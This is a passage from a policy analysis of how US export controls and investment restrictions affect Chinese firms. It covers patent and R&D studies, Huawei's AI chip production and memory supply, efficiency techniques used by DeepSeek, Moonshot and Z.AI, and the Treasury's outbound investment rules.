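| Buyers: patents related to controlled products | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
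| Buyers: other patents | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% |
| Buyers: inventors named on patents | 14% | +2.3 points | +30.4% |
| Domestic suppliers: related patents | 2% | +4.4 points | +361% |

China doesn't seem to have switched to buying the controlled goods from other countries, although some critics had predicted it would. The value of imports from countries other than the United States shows no clear change, and total imports of the controlled goods fell by more than half.

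A worldwide revision of customs codes in 2007 retired several codes on the controlled list, including those for telephone switching equipment. Liu and colleagues do not describe converting old codes to new ones. If they didn't convert them, some imports only appear to have stopped. The change in codes would affect goods from every country, so it can't explain why American sales fell so much more than other countries' sales. But it could hide a rise in purchases from elsewhere, and the 55.4 per cent would then be too high.

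The rise in R&D spending is less solid than it looks. Most of the firms reported no R&D, which rules out an ordinary logarithm, so Liu and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead:

asinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1))

This behaves like a logarithm for large values and equals zero at zero. Unfortunately, when many firms move from zero to something, the resulting percentage depends on the unit of measurement. The coefficient on R&D is 0.395. If Liu and colleagues had recorded the same spending in units a thousand times smaller, the 3.6 per cent of firms that started doing R&D would each have added another ln(1,000), or 6.9, and the coefficient would have been

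0.395 + 0.036 × 6.9 = 0.643

which converts to a rise of about 90 per cent rather than 49.1. The safer finding is that the share of firms doing any R&D rose by 3.6 points from a base of 32 per cent. Even that is no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues match each firm to a similar one.

Liu and colleagues still find the increase in patents after matching. They also find it when they count only invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted, so it is unlikely that firms were merely filing low-quality applications. But the increase is small in absolute terms, from about 0.24 applications a year for the average buyer to 0.34, or about one more application per firm every ten years. Around four-fifths of the additional patents were unrelated to the controlled products. Liu and colleagues interpret this as broad adaptation to the loss of inputs, but it could also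 mean that these firms were becoming more inventive for other reasons.

The buyers' sales fell by 3.4 per cent relative to the comparison firms, though that estimate is only marginally significant, and their capital fell by 5.7 per cent. Being put on the Entity List is a far bigger shock. Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms lost around half their revenue. A manufacturer that loses one type of imported machine can still pay its engineers to look for an alternative, so the 2007 results may overstate how well a listed firm would respond.

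Suppliers give better evidence of substitution, because their additional patents were concentrated in the controlled technologies. Their related patents rose by 361 per cent, but only from about 0.02 a year to 0.09. Neither their R&D spending nor their total patents clearly rose, so they may have redirected existing research rather than done more of it.

The supplier data also have a serious weakness. Liu and colleagues say these firms sold to the affected buyers before 2007, but the tax records linking suppliers to buyers begin in 2014. A firm that invented a substitute in 2009 and won a customer with it in 2012 would count as an existing supplier. Its substitution would be real, but including it would make the typical supplier's response look larger than it was.

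### Suppliers of firms on the Entity List

More recently, Peking University economists Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, identified 126 publicly traded Chinese suppliers of firms on the Entity List, along with American suppliers of such firms. They marked their January 2025 draft "very preliminary", so the exact numbers may change.

Over roughly a month around the news that a customer had been listed, shares of its Chinese suppliers rose 3.48 per cent more than their usual relationship with the market would predict, according to a conference poster on the study. Shares of American suppliers fell 2.93 per cent on the same measure. Investors evidently expected Chinese suppliers to take some of the Americans' business.

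The draft also reports that the Chinese suppliers became more profitable and filed more patents, while American suppliers lost revenue and their patents became less valuable. These results cover more of the steps from new orders to new inventions than the 2007 study does. However, Liu, Ruan and Zheng could confirm only 74 of the 126 Chinese companies as suppliers before the listing. Any that became suppliers afterwards may have won the business because they were already improving.

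State-owned companies led the recent increase in patents among suppliers. After 2007 the gains came from private firms, although Liu and colleagues had too few state-owned firms in their data to draw more than a few conclusions about them. The patterns may differ because Beijing now tells state companies to replace American technology. If so, the recent gains result as much from Chinese policy as from higher demand. The Peking University economists also find more patents at the listed firms themselves, which contradicts Cao and colleagues and is a reason to treat the economists' other findings with a little caution.

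### Chinese AI chips

AI chips are a harder test of domestic substitution. The United States restricts sales to China of the best chips, the memory they use and the machines that make both. These controls apply to the whole country. Huawei and SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes most of Huawei's processors, are also on the Entity List.

By market share, substitution is well advanced. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 per cent from a year earlier (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Huawei had 28 per cent of the market, Alibaba's chip company T-Head 7, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3, a total of 47 per cent without smaller Chinese makers. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules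 frontier training*, put the Chinese share slightly higher. Huawei's chairman has since said that the company outsells Nvidia in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

American controls are only part of the reason for the change in shares. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) notes that Beijing promotes local chips and requires companies to get approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. Huawei has also replaced only some of Nvidia's lost sales. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped about 270,000 more.

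Other makers are also struggling to expand. Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware thought factory yields and memory supply might prevent it from reaching that target. A 5 per cent share of IDC's total is only about 100,000 chips in half a year.

### Who makes the parts

Many of the parts in Huawei's chips are foreign, so the chips are not fully domestic substitutes. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Huawei had evaded the controls to get more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei used those dies for much of its chip production in 2024 and 2025. Chinese firms also stockpiled some 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to the processor quickly, before the United States restricted it in December 2024.

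Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The forecast depends heavily on where the chips' memory comes from.

| Ascend chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

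About a third of the chips therefore need foreign HBM, and only 16 per cent have Chinese HBM. Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling figures are speculative, and even the 240,000 may be optimistic. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing a modern type of HBM in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. But in late October 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) described CXMT as planning to start production, with only 20 to 30 per cent of its output so far usable. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its own.

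The chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts each company's output into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, because its best one has about half an H100's arithmetic performance. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s. These figures use the chips' specifications on paper, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower because of its software.

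### Equipment, yields and software

Missing equipment is the hardest problem to solve. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so getting more orders for its chips doesn't help much. Epoch AI expects no Chinese version of the machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to.

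Yields are poor partly because SMIC has to use older machines in more complicated ways. They also limit how large a chip Huawei can afford to make. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 per cent. The same defect rate would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. For the 950 series, Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, which in this example would double the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. The price is a smaller processor.

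Yields should rise with practice, but engineers have fewer chances to correct their mistakes when each batch takes many months to finish. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from raw wafer to finished product, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

Huawei is trying to get around the lithography problem by stacking two layers of circuitry. American controls do not cover most of the bonding machines this requires, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the approach partly because the machines were available. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes such machines, rose from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 45 per cent by the end of that year. But Huawei does not plan to stack an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers in 2028.

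Extra demand seems to have helped software most. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger and harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers, but they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Since then the two companies have worked closely together. In September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its basic programming tools. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the partnership as a trade between DeepSeek, which can't buy the computing power it needs, and Huawei, which has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove its chips on. Chu (2026) reported in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that on 1 December DeepSeek also published the system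 it uses to run models on Ascend, so other developers can avoid much of the work of adapting their own systems.

Shan and Patel already consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI thinks the software is still years behind CUDA. Both could be right, since DeepSeek's very capable engineers may work well with software that other developers find difficult to use.

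### Training leading models

Chinese chips run finished models well. Training a model is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips were still struggling with training.

That same month the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model after the main and most expensive stage of training, so this was a smaller achievement than carrying out that main stage. But Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, listed five models trained on Chinese chips and found more laboratories trying such chips for the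 earlier stages. In July Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models, according to Li's headline.

DeepSeek now plans to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper's unnamed industry sources, relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If it does and V5 is competitive, that will be much stronger evidence of recovered capability than any patent count. The failure with R2 is a good reason to wait for V5 before concluding that capability has recovered.

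### Substitution is not the same as recovery

Rises in China's domestic market share, patents and R&D, which critics of export controls like to quote, are compatible with the controls working. Suppose Chinese developers would have bought 100 units of computing power from Nvidia, but a control stops them and Chinese factories supply 40 units instead. The domestic share has gone from zero to 100 per cent, and domestic patents and R&D have probably risen too, but the developers have 60 per cent less computing power than they would have had.

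Chinese chips do not seem to have made up for the lost imports so far. In December 2026, Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on building it. Chi and Xu (2026) reported this in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, published in Global Times, a state newspaper with no obvious motive to exaggerate the shortage. Developers everywhere want more chips than they can get, so his complaint is weak evidence by itself, but DeepSeek's difficulties and Epoch AI's production estimates support the same conclusion.

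The critics' better argument is that controls may be building an industry that would otherwise have stayed small, and that it will keep growing. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of Nvidia's output in 2026. Whether this counts as catching up depends on whether a developer needs to match its rivals' computing power or just needs a large amount.

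It is also unclear how much of this growth the controls caused. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before the controls and would presumably have continued. The controls probably sped up software work, since DeepSeek had little reason to rewrite its tools for Huawei while it could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted. They have probably also slowed advanced chip manufacturing by denying SMIC machines it would otherwise have bought. For the rest of this decade, Chinese developers seem likely to lose more computing power from the blocked chips and machines than they gain from the extra domestic effort. That judgement depends heavily on one group's forecasts, and a successful V5 would weaken it.

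## What restricted AI firms choose to research

A Chinese AI developer that can't buy enough chips can try to manage with fewer. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI have all published ways to train or run models with less computing power. American export controls explain some of this work, above all the effort to adapt models to Chinese chips, but they probably explain less of the rest than many commentators assume. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), for instance, asserts that hardware constraints forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods. But laboratories with plenty of chips want efficient models too, and the most direct before-and-after comparison has serious flaws.

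### Why a shortage of chips favours efficiency research

When an input becomes scarce, firms profit more from research into using less of it, so they do more of that research. Economists call this induced innovation. Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 chips wants 10 per cent more computing power. It can buy 1,000 more chips for $30 million, or pay researchers $40 million to make its training methods 10 per cent more efficient, so it buys the chips. If export controls double the price of chips, the same purchase costs $60 million and the research becomes the cheaper option.

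The same arithmetic gives very large laboratories a reason to save compute. A 10 per cent efficiency gain is worth 1,000 chips to a laboratory with 10,000, and 10,000 chips to a laboratory with 100,000. American companies would therefore invest in efficiency even without restrictions on chip purchases, so a lot of efficiency research in China is not by itself evidence that controls caused it.

A simple identity shows how much efficiency research has to achieve:

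effective compute = number of chips × performance per chip × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a laboratory gets out of each calculation. A laboratory that loses half its chips must double its algorithmic efficiency to achieve the same results as before. If its remaining chips are also half as fast, it needs a fourfold improvement.

Publishing the improvement helps rivals as well. Suppose an American laboratory starts with four times as many chips as a Chinese one:

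| Stage | Chinese laboratory | American laboratory | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 times |
| Chinese laboratory loses half its chips | 5,000 | 40,000 | 8 times |
| Chinese laboratory doubles its efficiency | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 times |
| American laboratory adopts the method | 10,000 | 80,000 | 8 times |

The Chinese laboratory regains all its lost effective compute but ends up as far behind its rival as it was just after losing the chips. It avoids this only if it keeps the method secret or the method is much less useful on unrestricted hardware.

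Adopting someone else's method can take very little extra training. DeepSeek developed a form of "sparse attention", which lets a model consult only the most relevant parts of a long text. Z.AI then built it into its own model. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of extra training were enough to match the original model's performance, while DeepSeek had used 944 billion. An American laboratory could adopt the method in the same way.

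### Exploration, patent portfolios and borrowed knowledge

Most studies of the Entity List measure how much research firms do, but a few examine what kind. Liu and Wen (2025), in *Does U.S. Entity List impel Chinese AI enterprises to exploratory innovation?*, studied 168 listed Chinese AI firms. They distinguish exploratory innovation, in which a firm looks for new knowledge, from exploitative innovation, in which it refines what it already has. Listed firms that were better at acquiring knowledge through joint work with Chinese universities tended towards exploratory innovation, while firms that relied on Western patented technology tended away from it.

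These are correlations among listed firms, so they don't show whether listing makes the average AI firm more exploratory. The second correlation has two possible explanations. Firms that lose access to Western technology may return to research they already know, or firms that built on Western patents may have done incremental research all along. Either way, if BIS listed many more AI firms, those with strong links to Chinese universities would be the most likely to branch out.

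Listing may also change research at firms that BIS has not listed. Qian, Hu and Yang (2025), in *Reinventing or Refining*, ask whether unlisted firms in the same technical fields as listed ones spread their patents across more technologies to escape the danger or concentrate on their core technologies. Their conference abstract describes data from 1997 to 2024 but gives no result. The answer matters for a broad restriction because a move by unlisted firms out of a whole field would be much harder to notice than a fall in one company's patents.

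Patent citations show whose work Chinese AI inventors build on. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to identify AI patents among those granted in the United States since 1976 and in China since 2010. They then measured how readily Chinese patents cite American ones:

relative citation propensity = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

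A value of 1 means that a Chinese inventor is as likely to cite any given American patent as any given Chinese one. Fang and colleagues found that this value rose over time and was higher for Chinese AI patents than for other Chinese patents. But American AI patents were less likely than other American patents to cite Chinese work.

The upward trend is less convincing than the comparison between AI and other patents, because the propensity can rise without any change in what inventors cite. Suppose Chinese patents make 40,000 citations to 8 million American patents and 40,000 to 4 million Chinese ones, which gives a propensity of 0.5. If Chinese firms then file another 4 million patents that nobody cites, the propensity rises to 1. Chinese subsidies for filing patents make this a real possibility. Comparing AI with other patents in the same year avoids the problem because both propensities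 are calculated with the same patent totals.

The data end with patents granted in 2023, and most of those inventions must predate the chip controls of October 2022. Developers' technical reports are a better guide to later years, and they also describe much borrowing. In 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and co-authors published Muon, a training algorithm that speeds up learning. Moonshot modified it for the model in *Kimi K2* (2025), Z.AI modified it differently for GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for most parts of the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek also credits OpenAI, among others, for a trick in V4's attention mechanism. Chip controls evidently haven't cut these companies off from American ideas, as one would expect when the ideas are public.

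### How Chinese developers save compute

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, and its reasoning model R1 has the same architecture. Nvidia designed the H800 to satisfy the American rules of October 2022. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia did this partly by cutting the speed of the links between chips in a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Washington banned the H800 too in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released V3.

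The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Newspapers widely repeated the dollar figure, but it excludes all the earlier research and test runs, so it understates the cost of developing the model.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have used several methods to save calculations, memory or communication:

| Method | How it saves | Reported effect |
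|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Only a few of the model's sub-networks process each token | V3 needs 250 billion calculations per token in training; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion |
| Multi-head latent attention | The model stores a compressed record of the text so far | V3 stores 70 KB per token; Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 KB |
| 8-bit training | Most calculations use 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | An 8-bit parameter takes half the memory |
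| DualPipe | Chips calculate while data travels between servers | Hides most of the communication time in V3's training |
| Compressed and sparse attention | The model condenses earlier text and, in some layers, consults only part of it | With a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the calculations and 10% of the stored record of the earlier V3.2 |
| Linear attention | Some layers keep a record of fixed size | In Moonshot's K3, the record in 69 of 93 layers doesn't grow with the text |

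At 100,000 tokens, the stored record, known as the KV cache, takes up about 52 gigabytes for Llama and about 7 for V3. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so with long documents the difference largely determines how many users one server can handle.

Some of these savings have drawbacks. DualPipe required a second copy of the model's parameters in memory, although according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), later researchers found that a simpler version did not need it. Z.AI tested several attention mechanisms that use less computation on a small model and found that even the better ones were less accurate at retrieving details from long texts, by up to 7 points on one benchmark. It chose DeepSeek's sparse attention instead and called it "lossless by construction". In Z.AI's own results, however, the score on one long-document test fell from 66.3 to 63.0,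 while scores on two others rose.

Chinese developers have mostly used the savings to build bigger models. DeepSeek went from 671 billion parameters in V3 to 1.6 trillion in V4-Pro, and Moonshot went from 1 trillion in K2 to 2.8 trillion in K3, which activates 16 of its 896 experts for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) claims a 2.5-fold improvement in "scaling efficiency" over K2 from the new architecture, training methods and data together. By the identity above, that would more than offset having half as many chips, if the company's own estimate is right.

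It has not ended Moonshot's shortage. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, says the company had to stop taking new subscribers after the launch because it lacked compute. The model also needs a lot of hardware to run, and Kimi (2026) recommends in its launch announcement linking 64 or more chips with fast connections.

Those fast connections are hard to replace with software. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a model like V3, spread across chips joined by a standard 400-gigabit network, can produce at most 67 tokens a second for each user. The limit would be about 1,200 on a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips with much faster links. Real systems are slower than these theoretical limits, but the gap between the two limits is far larger than any of the algorithmic gains in the table.

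Slow links matter less than they used to for serving many users at once, because DeepSeek has since reorganised the work in V4 so that chips process one group of experts while the data for the next is still arriving. Each gigabyte per second of link speed is now enough to keep up with 6.1 trillion calculations per second. A chip that does 1,000 trillion would need about 163 gigabytes per second. Faster links would help little, so DeepSeek advises chipmakers not to keep increasing speeds beyond that point. A control that slows only the links would therefore restrict a V4-like model less than it restricted V3.

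### Making models run on Chinese chips

A second line of research aims to move models from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones. DeepSeek tested the V4 scheme on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, where it ran ordinary workloads 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as strong alternatives. Z.AI adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms: Huawei's Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame.

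Z.AI's account describes the work needed to run GLM-5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. At 16 bits each, the model's 750 billion parameters would take up 1,500 gigabytes, so Z.AI compressed the experts, which hold most of the parameters, to 4 bits to fit the whole model on one Huawei server. It then rewrote the slowest operations for the chip, in one case merging 13 small steps into one, and changed two widely used programs for running models so that the chip spent less time waiting.

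The company says the resulting server performs as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves the cost of processing long texts. The claim is hard to assess because the company doesn't name the foreign chips in that comparison. The claim is also about running a finished model rather than training one.

Hardware affects model design. Latent attention saves memory but requires more arithmetic each time the model produces a token. Z.AI points out that DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads (parallel units that compare tokens) in V3 to suit the H800, and that this number does not suit other hardware. Z.AI's GLM-5 has a third fewer heads than it otherwise would, which reduces the arithmetic needed to generate text without changing the amount needed for training. This is a small example of induced innovation, in which developers economize on different inputs depending on the chips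 they plan to use.

Much of the adaptation work would be pointless if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Adapting GLM-5 to a seventh platform, for example, doesn't make the model more capable. But some of this work may be useful elsewhere. *QUILT* (2026) describes a faster way to run sparse attention. It was tested on 16 Ascend chips with models from DeepSeek and Z.AI, though its design doesn't depend on any feature unique to Ascend.

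### How much of this the controls caused

The controls affected DeepSeek's design most clearly in how V3 moves data. Because the H800's links are slow, DeepSeek avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training, a common technique that needs constant communication. It also limited how many servers could hold the experts for any one token. DeepSeek removed this limit in V4, so it seems to have been a workaround rather than a lasting change of direction.

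Most of V3's other savings would have been just as valuable on an unrestricted H100. The H800 matched the H100 in memory speed and in the 8- and 16-bit arithmetic used for AI training, so latent attention, 8-bit training and the number of attention heads don't reflect the limits Washington imposed on the chip. The ideas also predate V3. DeepSeek had already used latent attention and its version of mixture of experts in V2, and it cites Google's GShard (2021) as an example of traditional mixture of experts. The V3 report cites research on low-precision training from 2017 onwards.

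The controls could still have encouraged this work by limiting the number of chips DeepSeek could buy. But Zhao and colleagues give a simpler motive, that small teams can't afford huge clusters. Alibaba's choices support this explanation. Alibaba faced the same controls, but Zhao and colleagues list it among the companies with clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. Its 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used every parameter for every token and stored almost five times as much data per token as V3. Scarcity seems to have made DeepSeek frugal, but lack of money may have mattered as much as the limited supply of legal chips.

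By 2026 long reasoning and agents, which work through tasks in many steps, had given every developer a reason to reduce the computation that attention requires. DeepSeek cites both as the reason for V4's design. A Chinese company might prefer not to complain about chips in public, so this doesn't settle why DeepSeek chose the design, but companies with no chip shortage are doing similar work. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the company describes as an "efficient" mixture-of-experts model, also replaces part of standard attention with a mechanism that needs less computation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model, cites both Nemotron and Moonshot's work on linear attention.

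Being on the Entity List does not seem to change a developer's research direction much. BIS listed Z.AI in January 2025 and has not listed DeepSeek, yet the two companies use the same sparse attention, similar mixture-of-experts designs and versions of the same training algorithm. Any effect of US restrictions on their research probably comes from the chip controls, which apply to both. However, two companies are a tiny sample, and Z.AI could be copying DeepSeek for reasons unrelated to its listing.

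Researchers occasionally say explicitly that export controls motivate their work. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) examines whether discarded cryptocurrency-mining cards can run language models, a question few laboratories with access to modern chips would study. Its stated aim is to relieve shortages that the controls have caused in places such as mainland China.

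A proper test would compare research topics in China and elsewhere before and after the controls. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, come closest. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for terms linked to six topics: model compression, cheap fine-tuning, fast inference (running a finished model), training compute, memory, and use on phones and other small devices. For each topic they calculated

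change in gap = (China − US in a given quarter) − (China − US in the third quarter of 2022)

where each term is the number of author contributions to papers on the topic. They conclude that China's relative emphasis on efficiency rose after October 2022, and they call this "consistent with" a response to the controls.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these counts, because the formula doesn't adjust for how fast each country's AI research grew overall. Suppose China and the United States each start with 1,000 contributions to AI papers, 100 of them on efficiency. Later China has 3,000 and the United States 2,000, and each still devotes a tenth to efficiency. The gap in efficiency contributions has grown from zero to 300 − 200 = 100, although neither country has changed direction. Jin and colleagues report that China's AI publications grew sharply relative to America's, so this could account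 for much of their result.

Counting by author also distorts the comparison, because a paper with ten Chinese authors counts ten times. If Chinese teams grew faster than American ones, China would seem to be doing more efficiency research even if it published the same number of papers.

The data also start in January 2022, which leaves only two quarters before the baseline, too few to check for an earlier trend. (One caption gives the baseline as 2020, presumably by mistake.) ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls and changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on. The comparison with the United States removes that effect only if researchers in both countries responded equally.

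The topics are another reason for doubt. When Jin and colleagues summarise the increase, they mention fine-tuning, inference, compression and small devices, but not training compute or memory, where a shortage of advanced chips should matter most. Work on small devices also has obvious commercial uses in a country that makes many phones and cameras.

Researchers could easily fix most of these problems by measuring efficiency papers as a share of each country's AI papers, counting each paper once, and starting in 2018. Until someone does so, the technical reports are the better evidence. They suggest that the controls caused most of the work on Chinese chips and some of the work on communication between chips, and probably further encouraged memory and compute savings that developers would have pursued anyway.

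### Compute for safety research

A laboratory that is short of chips might also cut back on safety research. If it has 10,000 chips and devotes 5 per cent of them to safety, its safety researchers have 500. If it loses half its chips and keeps the same share, they have 250. If it also cuts their share to 2 per cent to protect its main training run, they have 100. More efficient methods would make up for part of the loss, since they can reduce the number of chips that safety experiments need.

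None of the studies above measures whether this has happened. Jin and colleagues' six topics don't include safety, and the V3 report gives no separate figure for safety work. It shows that all of V3's post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, or less than 0.2 per cent. DeepSeek could therefore have doubled the whole stage while taking almost no chip-hours from the rest of the run.

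A lack of chips would be a poor explanation for a lack of safety training in a model like DeepSeek's V3. A shortage of skilled staff or management's priorities would be more likely reasons. Chip shortages may limit safety work more on newer models, because training them to reason and act as agents after the main training stage, and testing them on long tasks, both take far more compute. To find out, researchers would need laboratories to report how many chip-hours they spend on safety, including the experiments that DeepSeek's published total leaves out.

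## Limits on investment

The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI firms as well as their supply of chips. So far the investment limits seem to have harmed large developers fairly little, because other investors have bought the shares that Americans did not. Start-ups probably have more to lose, since early investors often give them practical help along with money. The evidence is much thinner than for the Entity List. The best of it comes from one well-documented share offering, a few stock prices and a count of the reports that investors have sent to the US Treasury.

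### What investors supply besides money

A venture capital fund buys a stake in a young private company and hopes to sell the stake at a profit when the company goes public or a bigger firm buys it, so the fund has good reason to help the company grow. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which contains the current outbound investment rule, cites this help as part of the case for restricting American investment, including prestige, management assistance, contacts with recruits and other investors, market access, and easier fundraising later.

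Suppose a Beijing start-up needs $20 million and can get it from either a Californian fund or a Chinese city government. The fund may be better at finding engineers and customers abroad, while the city may be better at arranging government contracts. If American law bars the fund from investing, the start-up can still get the $20 million from the city, but it loses any advantage the fund's help would have had over the city's, and a study that counted only dollars would miss that loss.

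Buying a company's shares on a stock exchange gives it much less than investing in it directly, because the money goes to whoever sold the shares and small shareholders rarely advise the management. A ban on such purchases hurts the company mainly by lowering its share price, so it has to give up a larger stake the next time it raises money.

### Two bans on opposite kinds of deal

The older ban stops Americans from buying or selling certain publicly traded securities of firms on the Treasury's Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, the eight companies it added on 16 December 2021 supported the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities. The Treasury had added SenseTime six days earlier. JD Supra's *End-of-Year Sanctions Target Chinese Supply Chains and AI, Quantum Computing, and Biotechnology* notes that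 all nine were already on the Entity List, so the investment ban added to existing restrictions on their supplies.

The ban takes effect in stages. The entry for the face-recognition company CloudWalk, reproduced in BankersOnline's *OFAC updates its lists* (2021), banned purchases from 60 days after the listing and gave existing holders a year to sell.

The outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, does nearly the reverse. It covers private deals, such as venture funding and joint ventures, and exempts publicly traded shares that carry only ordinary minority rights. For AI, the rule depends on what a system is for and how much computation went into training it:

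- Americans must notify the Treasury if they invest in a developer of a system trained with more than 10^23 operations, or one intended for certain uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.
- They may not invest if the system used more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if it trained mainly on biological sequence data. Systems intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use are off limits at any size.

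DeepSeek's V3 model falls between the two main thresholds. By DeepSeek's figures, training took about 250 billion operations for each of 14.8 trillion tokens:

250 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.7 × 10^24

An American fund could therefore have financed V3 as long as it notified the Treasury and had no reason to know that DeepSeek intended the model for a prohibited use. At V3's efficiency and the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting a chip, 10^23 operations cost about $150,000 and 10^25 cost about $15 million. Almost all serious attempts to train a language model exceed the lower threshold, but only the largest exceed the upper one.

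Americans may not make a covered investment in a firm on the Entity List or the Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list if the firm does any work covered by the rule, even work that would normally require only notification. Z.AI's place on the Entity List therefore cuts it off from private American funding even for models below the upper threshold, although the list itself contains no investment ban.

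The US Treasury doesn't review deals in advance, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2024). Investors have to decide for themselves whether the rule applies, and they risk penalties if they get it wrong. That probably encourages over-compliance, especially when a start-up can't say how much computation its next model will need.

### The proposed ban on funding AI developers

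Congress put the outbound programme into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act had no immediate effect because the Treasury first had to write new regulations (Orrick, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments*, 2025). The Treasury published a draft on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The law requires a final version by 13 March 2027.

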